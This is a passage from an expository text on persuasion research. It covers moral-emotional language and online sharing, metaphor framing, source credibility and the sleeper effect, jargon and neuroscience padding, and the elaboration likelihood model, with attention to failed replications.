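In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (2021), Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn reproduced these results from the original data and then applied the method to six new sets of messages. They found the effect in only two sets, one about COVID-19 and one about the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. When they added the original study's controls, the effect disappeared from the COVID-19 messages. In messages about the #MeToo movement, each moral-emotional word was associated with 9% fewer shares.

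They then tested the deliberately silly theory that people share messages because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. This "XYZ contagion" appeared in four of the six sets. In the #MeToo messages, each X, Y or Z went with 13% more shares. In five of the six sets, the letter count predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did by itself.

Nobody thinks that the letter Z makes people share messages. But in a set of 150,000 messages, almost any feature of the text will be related to something else that affects sharing, such as the message's length or the kind of person who wrote it, and even a weak relation will be statistically significant. Researchers can try to control for these other factors, but they must choose which ones, and must also decide how to treat the handful of messages that get 100,000 retweets when most get none. Burton and colleagues ran the analysis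 with many defensible combinations of these choices and found positive, negative and null effects of moral-emotional words.

The word list is another weak point. It agreed quite well with human judgements about which #MeToo messages expressed a moral view, but did little better than chance on a collection of hate speech. A program that counts words cannot distinguish "shame" used to condemn an opponent from "shame" in "what a shame".

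Members of the original team responded with much more data. A preprint that Hendrix reported in April 2021 extended the work to five new topics, including the killing of George Floyd and the controversy over masks. The published version, Brady, Rathje and colleagues' *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025), includes a replication with 849,266 messages, in which each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more shares. The team had fixed the analysis for this replication in advance. When they combined 27 studies from five laboratories, the figure was 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 19%. They also found the effect when they identified moral-emotional content with the language model GPT-3.5 instead of the word list, which partly answers the complaint about counting words.

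This makes it hard to dismiss the 2017 result as a fluke of three topics, though it also suggests that the first estimate was too high. The objection about causes remains, because a correlation can appear in every data set and still have another explanation. For example, people may write "evil" mostly about events that others would have shared anyway.

An experiment can deal with that problem by changing the wording while keeping the event the same. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) ran such experiments and concluded that moral-emotional wording increases people's intention to share political messages. Strong partisans were especially likely to share them. However, the participants only reported what they would share, which may differ from what they share in public.

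The effect probably also varies with the subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed an individual. When the subject was a failure of governance, the effect weakened and sometimes reversed. Ordinary users gained more from such language than verified and institutional accounts did. An average of 12% could therefore hide large gains for some writers and losses for others.

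This research doesn't establish that moral-emotional words change anyone's mind. Someone who shares "The council is poisoning our children" very likely opposed the council already. She may share it to show her neighbours whose side she is on, or to mock it. Brady and Van Bavel found that people who shared messages with moral-emotional language appeared more committed to their own political side, but also less open-minded and less worth talking to for anyone on the other side. So wording that helps a message spread among people who agree with it may make it less persuasive to those who don't. Still, a message that more people see has more chances to persuade someone.

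### Charismatic speech

Fewer experiments have studied admiration and enthusiasm, but one measured how much work people did. In *"Just Words? Just Speeches?"* (2022), John Antonakis, Giovanna d'Adda, Roberto Weber and Christian Zehnder hired temporary workers to prepare letters for a charity's fundraising campaign. Some workers first heard a standard speech about the job. Others heard a speech that used many of the devices Antonakis associates with charismatic leaders, such as metaphors, stories, rhetorical questions and expressions of moral conviction, and the speaker delivered it with livelier gestures and a more animated voice. The second group produced about 17% more. Paying workers more for higher output had a comparable effect but cost considerably more.

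The researchers also played speeches to people in a laboratory before a game in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. Speeches with more charismatic elements raised contributions by up to 19%, but the effect depended on the social setting in which people heard them.

The 17% increase in output is evidence that rhetoric can affect behaviour, but it is less clear which part of the speech caused it. Both the words and the voice were different, and a story about the people a charity helps may give listeners a reason to work harder as well as a warm feeling. We therefore can't attribute the extra output to emotive language alone. The workers could also have packed letters faster without changing any belief.

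### Beasts and viruses

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison and asked what the city should do. In one experiment the reports differed by a single word, describing crime as either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city. Among people who read "beast", 71% proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". People who read "virus" were more likely to suggest dealing with causes such as poverty. The 17-point gap in support for enforcement was larger than the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

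When the researchers asked people what in the report had influenced them, hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor. Most pointed to the crime statistics, which were identical in both versions. The metaphor also had no effect when it came at the end of the report, so it seems to have shaped how people understood the details that followed. This is quite different from the habit of passion Berkeley described. Both words are unpleasant, and "virus" may have worked mainly as a compressed and rather bad argument from analogy, by suggesting that crime spreads and has a source.

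Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers did not find the effect in the four experiments reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version of the crime report with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they asked people for their preferences before and after reading. People favoured enforcement more after reading, whichever version they read. The original study could not have shown this because it had no version without a metaphor and did not measure preferences beforehand.

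Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about the proposed measures had shifted since their first studies, and that the metaphor still made a difference after they accounted for this. Even if they are right, an effect that depends so much on which options the researchers offer is not robust. In a broader review, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined experiments that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones. They found an average correlation of only 0.07 between metaphor and persuasion, which is equivalent to roughly a seventh of a standard deviation, about half of Tannenbaum's average for fear.

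### The effects side by side

The figures below measure different things, so ranking them by size would be misleading. The last column matters more than their size. The largest opinion gap comes from two phrases that may refer to different things. In comparisons that keep the content nearly the same, the effects range from none detectable to about 20 points.

| Comparison | What researchers measured | Difference | Was the content the same? |
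|---|---|---|---|
| "Assistance to the poor" or "welfare" (Smith) | Share saying the country spends too little | 43.7 points | Doubtful: a purpose or existing programmes |
| "The military, armaments, and defense" or "national defense" (Smith) | Share saying the country spends too little | 0.7 points, not significant | Nearly |
| "Government assistance" or "government welfare" (YouGov) | Several opinions about benefits | None detected | Nearly |
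| "Not allow" or "forbid" (Rugg) | Share opposing speeches against democracy | 21 points | Yes in logic, though people may read the verbs differently |
| Fear appeal or a milder message or none (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.29 standard deviations | Usually not |
| Each additional moral-emotional word (Brady and colleagues) | Shares on social media | 12% more | No: different messages, not an experiment |
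| Charismatic or standard speech (Antonakis and colleagues) | Work output | About 17% more | No: wording, stories and delivery all changed |
| Crime as "beast" or "virus" (Thibodeau and Boroditsky) | Share proposing enforcement | 17 points | Yes, apart from what the metaphor implies |
| The same metaphors, with a neutral version added (Steen and colleagues) | Preference for enforcement | None detected | Yes, apart from what the metaphor implies |

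## How names, titles and technical language produce deference

Berkeley thought the words "Aristotle hath said it" were enough to make some people submit, though they mention only Aristotle, whereas a frightening leaflet at least mentions a danger. Locke had described the same tactic twenty years earlier, in book IV of the *Essay*, and called it the *argumentum ad verecundiam*. *Verecundia* means modesty or shame, and Locke was describing what makes a listener stop arguing. Logic textbooks now usually translate the phrase as "appeal to authority" and discuss when an authority's opinion is good evidence.

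In his account, one person supports an opinion by citing men whose learning, rank or power has made their names respected. People think it immodest to question someone of established standing, and insolent to prefer one's own judgement to that of a learned doctor or an ancient author. The person citing the authorities therefore expects to win, and calls anyone who holds out impudent, though neither side has discussed whether the opinion is true.

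Locke objects that another man isn't right just because I respect him too much to contradict him. "I may be modest, and therefore not oppose another man's persuasion," he writes. Modesty might make me readier to receive the truth, but I can get it only from proofs and arguments. He also distinguishes winning people's assent from silencing them. Elsewhere in the chapter, he remarks that people who lose a scholastic debate usually admit that their opponent is the better debater but keep their own opinion.

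Suppose a professor of toxicology tells the town meeting that the treated water will be unsafe. Anna agrees because she thinks toxicologists know about such things. Ben has doubts but keeps quiet because he would look foolish arguing about chemistry with a professor. Carla arrives late and doesn't know who is speaking, but she hears a long sentence about enamel mineralisation and assumes that anyone so hard to follow must understand the subject deeply. All three seem to defer. But Ben may vote the other way in a secret ballot, because he deferred only while other people were watching. Carla would have been just as impressed by an actor who had memorised the sentence.

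### An order from a doctor

Ben's situation is hard to study, because someone who obeys an authority may trust him, be afraid to question him, or both. A well-known hospital experiment, *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), has this problem. Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man telephone 22 nurses, introduce himself as a doctor they had never met, and tell them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules did not allow doctors to prescribe by telephone. The capsules were harmless, and an observer stopped 21 of the nurses as they were about to give them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused.

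Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977). They used Valium, which the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues as they normally would. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The nurses in the original study may have complied because they trusted the doctor's knowledge or because they were afraid to challenge him. Knowing the drug would help nurses judge the dose for themselves, and talking to a colleague would make it easier to challenge the doctor. Rank and Jacobson changed both, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Nurses may also have become less submissive in the decade between the studies.

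### The same article under another name

Questionnaires are better suited to studying deference like Anna's, because a student filling one in has little reason to worry about offending the author of a magazine article. The classic experiment is Hovland and Weiss's *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), which gave history students at Yale a booklet of four articles, each with an author or publication named at the end. An article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. An article on whether television would close cinemas was attributed to either *Fortune* magazine or a gossip columnist. The other two were about antihistamines and a steel shortage. Five days earlier, in what seemed to be an unrelated survey, 94% of the students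 had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had said the same of *Pravda*.

The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions. For each kind of source, the researchers took the percentage of cases in which a student's opinion moved towards the article's conclusion and subtracted the percentage in which it moved away. This net change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students did about equally well on questions about the facts in either case, so they had apparently read *Pravda* as carefully as Oppenheimer. The effect varied a lot by topic. On submarines, the net change was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*, but on cinemas it was slightly higher for the gossip columnist than for *Fortune*.

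The name also affected how students judged the reasoning. Among those who had not already agreed with an article, 50% thought the facts justified its conclusion when it came from a trusted source, compared with 37% when the same article came from a distrusted one. So a respected name can influence even people who read the argument, by making them judge it more favorably.

It is less clear that these students were deferring to anyone. No group read an unsigned article, so perhaps Oppenheimer's name added nothing and *Pravda*'s put readers off. Hovland and Weiss leaned towards this explanation and said that future research would need a neutral baseline. The same doubt applies to many later experiments, which compare a good source with a bad one. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, in which credible sources changed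 attitudes by an average of 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations more than less credible ones when researchers measured attitudes immediately after the message. That is somewhat larger than the average effect of a fear appeal.

### After a few weeks

Hovland and Weiss questioned the students again four weeks later. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points, while agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. The net change in opinion from before the reading was now about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones, so a trusted name no longer gave an advantage.

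Psychologists call a delayed rise of this kind the sleeper effect. Hovland and other colleagues had coined the term after finding that an army film changed US soldiers' opinions on some points more after nine weeks than after five days. They suspected that the soldiers had at first discounted the film as propaganda and then forgotten where they had learned its message. But many of the Yale students could still name the sources after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people may remember a source but stop thinking of it when the topic comes up. For example, someone may know that *Pravda* published an article about submarines but think only of the article's arguments when asked about submarines.

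Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues called the sleeper effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate" in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (1988), and ran a long series of experiments to find out what it required. It appeared mostly when people learned about the bad source after reading the message, as in the Yale booklets, which put the names last. They suggested that the message and the warning about its source act like two opposing messages, and that the later one fades faster.

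Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined the available studies and found that after people read a message with a discrediting cue, persuasion later rose by an average of only 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations. A typical study had about 27 people in that group, far too few to detect a change that small. The rise was larger when the arguments and the cue had both made a strong impression at first, which makes sense because a weak argument has no lasting effect that could reappear later. It was also larger when readers were able and motivated to think about the message.

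So most discredited messages become little more persuasive with time. But a discrediting label can lose its effect even when belief in the message doesn't rise. *Source memory for advertisements* describes an experiment in which people read product claims that came from either a trustworthy testing organisation or an advertisement. The advertising label made the claims much less credible at first, but had far less effect when participants rated them again later. If the council prints "paid for by the bottled-water industry" at the foot of a leaflet, the label may help readers most on the day the leaflet arrives.

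Weak messages from credible sources can also become more persuasive over time, as Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2016) report in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*. This may be because people forget how poor the argument was but remember that someone respectable made it.

### Nonsense from a scientist

The Yale articles contained facts and arguments, so a student could reasonably think that Oppenheimer would have chosen better ones than *Pravda*. A source has much less to vouch for when the text is meaningless. *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) used two short passages from a website that strings New Age buzzwords into grammatical sentences. Each of the 10,195 participants, from 24 countries, saw one passage attributed to a particle physicist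 and the other to a spiritual leader, with the pairing chosen at random.

On a seven-point credibility scale, people rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points higher than the guru's on average. The scientist scored higher in every country, though by less in Japan, China and India. About 76% of people rated his passage at or above the midpoint, compared with 55% for the guru's. The scientist's lead shrank by about 0.21 points for each standard deviation increase in religiosity, but very religious people still didn't prefer the guru, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

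The median rating was exactly the midpoint, which people may have chosen because they couldn't tell whether the passage was true. They also had nothing to gain by getting it right. So the result doesn't show that three quarters of people will believe any nonsense from a physicist. Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that when someone can't evaluate a claim, relying on the reputation of the speaker's profession may be sensible. Experts sometimes say things that sound absurd but turn out to be true.

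The two men also differed in more than their titles. The physicist appeared in an old-fashioned suit before a blackboard full of equations, and the guru appeared in robes before a purple galaxy. The scenery may have contributed to the effect, and, as at Yale, nobody rated an unsigned passage. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite another experiment that deals with both problems. In it, adding just a famous name, such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama, made nonsense seem more profound than the same nonsense with no author.

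### The guru effect

If the passage had been in plain English, people could have seen that it was empty. The French anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, in *The Guru Effect* (2010), argues that obscurity can help a respected author. Readers who don't understand a text ought to suspend judgement, but too often, he says, they "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". In a French version, *L’Effet-Gourou* (2009), he recalls noticing this in the Paris of Sartre, Lacan and Derrida.

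His explanation starts from an assumption listeners make in ordinary conversation, that a speaker has something to tell them that is worth the effort of understanding. If a stranger on a bus says something baffling, they briefly try to interpret it, then give up and blame the stranger. If a famous philosopher says it, they are more likely to blame themselves. They already trust him to have important thoughts, so they take the difficulty as a sign that this thought was too deep to put simply. They try harder, and any meaning they eventually find seems more valuable because of the work it took. Those who find none can still believe that the sentence means something important.

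Admirers then take one another's enthusiasm as evidence that there is something to understand, and embarrassment like Ben's at the town meeting may keep them from admitting that they are lost. The author's reputation can therefore grow without anybody having checked what the sentences mean.

Obscure text is also hard to refute. In the same passage as *ad verecundiam*, Locke describes the *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, in which a speaker demands that his opponent either accept his proof or produce a better one. Someone who can't follow the proof would struggle to do either.

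But difficulty is a poor guide to whether a text is right or wrong. Many particle physics papers are correct, though most people can't follow them. In Sperber's account, obscurity impresses readers only when it comes from a guru, someone they already revere. This leaves open whether technical or mysterious language can impress people who know nothing about its author.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

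Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested this with psychology explanations in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). One of their topics was the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own knowledge when they imagine someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants read these explanations with an added remark that brain scans had traced the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. The remark was the same in both cases and did not help explain the effect.

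Participants rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to +3. Among 81 people without training in the subject, adding neuroscience hardly changed the average rating of good explanations, which went from 0.86 to 0.90. The average for bad ones rose from −0.73 to 0.16, from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. These readers still rated good explanations higher than bad ones, but the gap was about half as large.

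Twenty-two students on an introductory neuroscience course were also impressed by the irrelevant neuroscience, and they still were after a term of lectures. A group of 48 experts, however, thought no better of the bad explanations when it was added and thought less of the good ones, presumably because they could see that it was padding.

The versions with neuroscience were also longer, and people may prefer longer explanations. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), Weisberg, Jordan Taylor and Emily Hopkins found that they do, but that adding neuroscience made explanations more appealing regardless of length. A plain reference to the brain worked as well as jargon. The same team reported in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (2016) that people also like irrelevant information from a more basic science in other fields, such as chemistry in an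 explanation of something biological. Readers may therefore be applying a reasonable idea, that good explanations often describe underlying processes, to cases where the description doesn't help explain anything. If so, they are making a mistake in reasoning more than deferring to impressive words.

Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin combined 60 experiments in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy* (2024). Adding neuroscience to an explanation had a small average effect on people's judgments, though the effect varied considerably between studies. It was stronger when researchers asked how satisfying an explanation was than when they asked how convincing it was or asked mock jurors for a verdict. So a sentence about the frontal lobe may make readers feel they understand something without changing their decisions much.

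Pictures of brains have been less persuasive than words about them. In *Seeing Is Believing* (2008), David McCabe and Alan Castel gave students short articles with dubious conclusions, such as that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities use the temporal lobe. Students rated the scientific reasoning higher when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart. The finding became famous, but Robert Michael and colleagues could not reproduce it reliably. In *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), they reported ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. When they pooled their results with the original data, the image made little or no difference.

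### A borrowed equation

Technical decoration can sway academics, at least outside their own fields. For *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two pieces of research, one in anthropology and one in sociology, from their abstracts. He chose one of the abstracts at random and added a sentence presenting a mathematical model. The equation in that sentence came from an unrelated paper and made no sense in its new context.

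Among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, 62% gave the higher rating to whichever abstract had the equation. Among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, 46% did, about what we would expect if the equation had no effect. The size of the difference is uncertain because the study had only 200 people, spread over several fields. But the pattern resembles Weisberg's, in that people were impressed by a technique they could not assess.

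Authors who use mathematics have usually had to learn some, so an equation is indirect evidence about the person who wrote it, much as a white coat is about its wearer. A reader of these abstracts might therefore say that she was deferring to the author rather than to the equation itself. This is a fair defence while equations are hard to produce, but it is much weaker when a language model writes the abstract. The model has no degree or reputation, yet it can add a plausible equation or a reference to the frontal lobe to any argument in seconds. It would have to name Oppenheimer to borrow his authority, and a reader could then check whether he had ever said such a thing.

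### Profound-sounding nonsense

In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues gave 280 students ten sentences that contained no argument. Websites had generated them at random from a list of buzzwords. One was "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". The students saw no author's name and rated each sentence from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of students gave the sentences an average above 3, and 18% gave an average below 2.

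People who were more impressed tended to score lower on verbal ability and on problems with a tempting wrong answer, and to believe more in the paranormal. In a later experiment, participants gave low profundity ratings to plain statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention", so people were not just calling everything profound.

Craig Dalton objected in *Bullshit for You; Transcendence for Me* (2016) that a reader can find a worthwhile thought in a sentence that nobody meant. This is true, and it makes the ratings harder to interpret, since a student who found her own thought in the sentence wasn't deferring to anyone. Finding a sentence profound is also very different from changing one's mind, and these sentences made no claim clear enough to accept.

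Difficult language can also make readers think less of the writer. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Daniel Oppenheimer replaced many of the words in graduate school application essays with longer synonyms, and readers became less inclined to admit the applicants. He also gave people one of two translations of a passage from Descartes. Those who read the plainer translation thought the author more intelligent, even when they knew it was Descartes.

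The long words in these essays made them harder to read without suggesting that the writer knew more. Weisberg and Eriksson, by contrast, added what looked like evidence or method. Carla is therefore more likely to be impressed by a mention of enamel mineralisation, which sounds like a research finding, than by "utilise" in place of "use".

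## When people weigh arguments and when they respond to cues

The experts in Weisberg's experiment recognised the added neuroscience as padding, but people without training found it convincing. Persuasion researchers had seen similar differences for decades. A respected source made a message more persuasive in some experiments, made no difference in others and occasionally made the message less persuasive. Around 1980, psychologists developed two theories that explain these differences by how hard people think about a message.

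### Two theories

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1986) assume that people want correct opinions but can't examine every message they meet. By "elaboration" they mean careful thought about an issue, in which a person compares the arguments in a message with what she already knows. How much a voter thinks about the resident's leaflet depends partly on her motivation. She will read it more carefully if the water comes out of her own tap, or if she enjoys puzzling things out. It also depends on her ability. A chemist can assess the trial more easily than a bus driver can, but neither can do it in a ten-second glance at the leaflet.

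When motivation and ability are both high, people tend to take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and their opinion depends mainly on the merits they see in the arguments. When either is low, they tend to take the peripheral route, and cues matter more. The two routes are ends of a scale, and most readers are somewhere in between. The peripheral route includes simple association, as when the Staatses paired names with pleasant words, but it can also involve some reasoning. Petty and Cacioppo compare it to a student who hasn't prepared for a multiple-choice exam and, instead of thinking about the subject, decides to try "b" because the last two answers were "c". They predict that opinions formed through the central route will last longer, stand up better to counter-arguments and be a better guide to behaviour.

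Shelly Chaiken makes a similar division in her heuristic-systematic model. In systematic processing, people examine all the information they think relevant. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule they have learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right". Chaiken lists a message's length, its number of arguments and the speaker's likeability among the cues people may use this way.

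The theories differ most over how the two kinds of thinking combine. Petty and Cacioppo held that cues generally lose influence as people think harder about the arguments. Chaiken emphasised that both can operate at once, so a cue may add to the effect of the arguments or change how people interpret them. A change in interpretation would explain why Hovland and Weiss's students found the same facts more convincing when they came from a trusted source. Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran tested for this effect in 1994 with descriptions of a telephone answering machine, which they attributed to either a respected consumer magazine or a discount store. Among students with a reason to take the task seriously, a clear description could override the source. When the description was ambiguous, the magazine's name improved these students' opinion of the machine, partly by making their thoughts about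 its features more favourable.

### An exam next year or in ten years

Chaiken (1980) had already found roughly the pattern that both theories predict. Students who had a stake in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they liked the speaker. Students without a stake changed theirs more when they liked the speaker, regardless of the number of arguments. But people can notice that a message has six arguments without considering any of them, so Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, kept the number at eight and varied their quality.

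Researchers told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor was considering changes of policy, and asked them to rate a recorded report for possible broadcast. Every recording proposed that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. In the strong version, one argument was that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. In the weak version, one was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Half the students believed that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a class at a local high school. Half read that the changes would start the following year, and half that the changes would start in ten years, long after the students had left.

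The table gives the students' average attitudes to the exam in standard deviations, where zero is the average for everyone in the study. Eighteen students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| What students heard | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments from the commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments from the high school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments from the commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
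| Weak arguments from the high school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments were almost as persuasive from the high school class (0.61) as from the commission (0.64). Weak arguments left students less favourable than those who had heard nothing, even when the commission presented them. Averaged over the two sources, strong arguments raised attitudes by 1.1 standard deviations compared with weak ones. Attributing the arguments to the commission rather than the class raised attitudes by only about 0.1, averaged over the two kinds of argument.

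For the students who would never sit the exam, however, the source mattered more than the arguments. When the commission was the source, they liked the proposal almost as much after weak arguments (0.25) as after strong ones (0.40). When the class was the source, their ratings were −0.64 after weak arguments and −0.12 after strong ones. On average, having the commission as the source raised ratings by 0.7 standard deviations, and strong arguments raised them by about 0.3.

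The uninvolved students responded less to the arguments and more to the source than the involved students did, which is the evidence for two routes to persuasion. Less attention alone should have weakened their response to both. They also recalled as many of the arguments, so they had apparently heard them but made less use of them.

The evidence that involved students used the arguments is stronger than the evidence that uninvolved students deferred to the commission. Only two of the eight groups differed reliably from the students who had heard nothing, and both were groups of involved students who had heard strong arguments. Some of the difference between the sources may also have come from students' dislike of the worse one, as with *Pravda* at Yale.

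The arguments also affected what students thought of the author. On an 11-point scale, strong arguments raised ratings of his qualifications by 2.7 points, while the commission's name raised them by 1.1. Aristotle wanted speakers to earn trust in this way, by what they said.

In *Central and Peripheral Routes* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and David Schumann got a similar result with a magazine advertisement. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, people who expected to soon choose that kind of product responded to the quality of the claims, while the others responded mainly to whether a celebrity endorsed it.

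### Nine arguments or three

If the number of arguments can work as a cue, a writer should be able to persuade uninterested readers by adding weak ones. Petty and Cacioppo tested this in a pilot study for *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). Uninvolved students agreed more after reading three strong and three weak arguments together than after reading either set alone. Among involved students, adding the weak arguments to the strong ones did not increase agreement.

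In the main experiment, students read either three or nine arguments for the exam, all strong or all weak, and again expected it to begin either the next year or in ten years. Uninvolved students agreed more with nine arguments than with three, and quality made much less difference to them. Quality mattered most to involved students. Nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones. So if the resident adds six more stories about families with colds, she may persuade more of the people who skim her leaflet but fewer of those who read it carefully.

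People may have learned to treat a message's length as a sign of its strength because good arguments often take longer to set out. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, used this idea to study how knowledge of an issue affects persuasion. People who could recall little about the issue were more easily persuaded by a longer message, while those who could recall more were more sensitive to the quality of its arguments.

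Time and attention should have a similar effect. In 1976 Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had students keep track of marks flashing on a screen while they listened to a message. As the task became more distracting, strong arguments became less persuasive and weak ones became more so. Distraction therefore doesn't always make people easier to persuade.

Giving people more arguments does not always persuade them more. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) describes an experiment in which some students became involved by voting on the questions for their own final exam. Nine arguments did not have a significantly greater overall effect than three. The arguments were of middling quality, which might explain why six more of them did not persuade the involved students, but uninvolved students should still have responded to the longer list.

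### How well the pattern holds

Early attempts to repeat the argument-quality result had mixed success. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, combined the existing experiments and found that the result depended on why people cared about the issue. When an issue affected people's own prospects, as the exam did, involvement made strong arguments more persuasive and, less consistently, weak arguments less persuasive. Both effects appeared mainly in studies by researchers connected with Ohio State University, where Petty and Cacioppo had trained. When an issue touched people's values, involvement generally made them harder to persuade. A voter who objects on principle to putting medicine in the water may care deeply about the vote and still give the trial very little weight.

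According to Simply Psychology, a 2015 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter combined 134 effects and broadly confirmed the model's prediction that argument quality matters more when people are thinking carefully. The 1981 result is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke of one laboratory.

The meaning of the result depends on how researchers tell a strong argument from a weak one. Petty and Cacioppo use a pretest, in which an argument counts as strong if people who think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if they have mostly unfavourable ones. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes an objection from the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe. He points out that if careful readers responded equally to "strong" and "weak" arguments, researchers would not conclude that the model was wrong. They could say instead that the arguments were not different enough.

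Pretesting is still useful for comparing people who think a lot with people who think a little, because both groups receive the same arguments. However, *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* examined the weak arguments in published studies and found that some promised smaller benefits than the strong ones, while others mentioned consequences that didn't matter to the participants. A student who prefers a bigger benefit has to pay attention to the content, but doesn't have to detect any flaw in the reasoning. These experiments therefore show when people use the content of a message, but they provide much less evidence about how well people reason with it.

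### At the copier

A famous experiment, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), seems to show people accepting a reason without noticing that it is empty. An experimenter approached 120 adults as they were about to use a library photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or "because I have to make copies", which explains little because anyone asking to use a copier has copies to make.

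When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed to the bare request, 93% to the request with the empty reason and 94% to the one with the real reason. When the experimenter had more pages, 24% agreed to the bare request, 24% to the one with the empty reason and 42% to the one with the real reason. Langer and her colleagues concluded that people follow a script for small favours, agreeing if the request includes anything phrased as a reason, but pay attention to the reason itself when the favour is larger.

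This fits the idea that people think harder when more is at stake, but the samples are small. With 15 people in each group, the gap between 60% and 93% is five more people saying yes. For the larger favour, the difference between real and empty reasons fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Valerie Folkes tried to repeat the study and did not get the original result. She also found that the reason mattered even for a small favour. People were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said she felt sick. A script that accepts anything after "because" would treat both alike. In a 1985 reply, which Petty and Cacioppo quote, Langer, Chanowitz and Blank said that by mindlessness they had always meant the absence of flexible thought, not of all thought. That makes their claim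 easier to defend but harder to distinguish from Folkes's.

Even if the original result is right, the people at the copier may not have made a mistake. Letting someone copy five pages is almost no trouble, and giving any explanation is a little more polite than giving none. They were also only doing a favour, which didn't require them to believe anything new.

### One cue, several roles

According to Petty and Cacioppo, the same feature of a message can work as a cue, serve as an argument, or affect how closely people pay attention. An attractive woman in a shampoo advertisement may make uninterested viewers like the product by association. Interested viewers may treat her hair as evidence that the shampoo works. Viewers who are undecided about whether to pay attention may listen more closely because she is attractive.

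This flexibility invites the complaint that the model can explain any result. Its defenders can attribute an increase in persuasion to attractiveness serving as a cue or an argument, and a decrease to attractiveness making people notice how bad the arguments were. One criticism Simply Psychology lists is that the model is hard to disprove.

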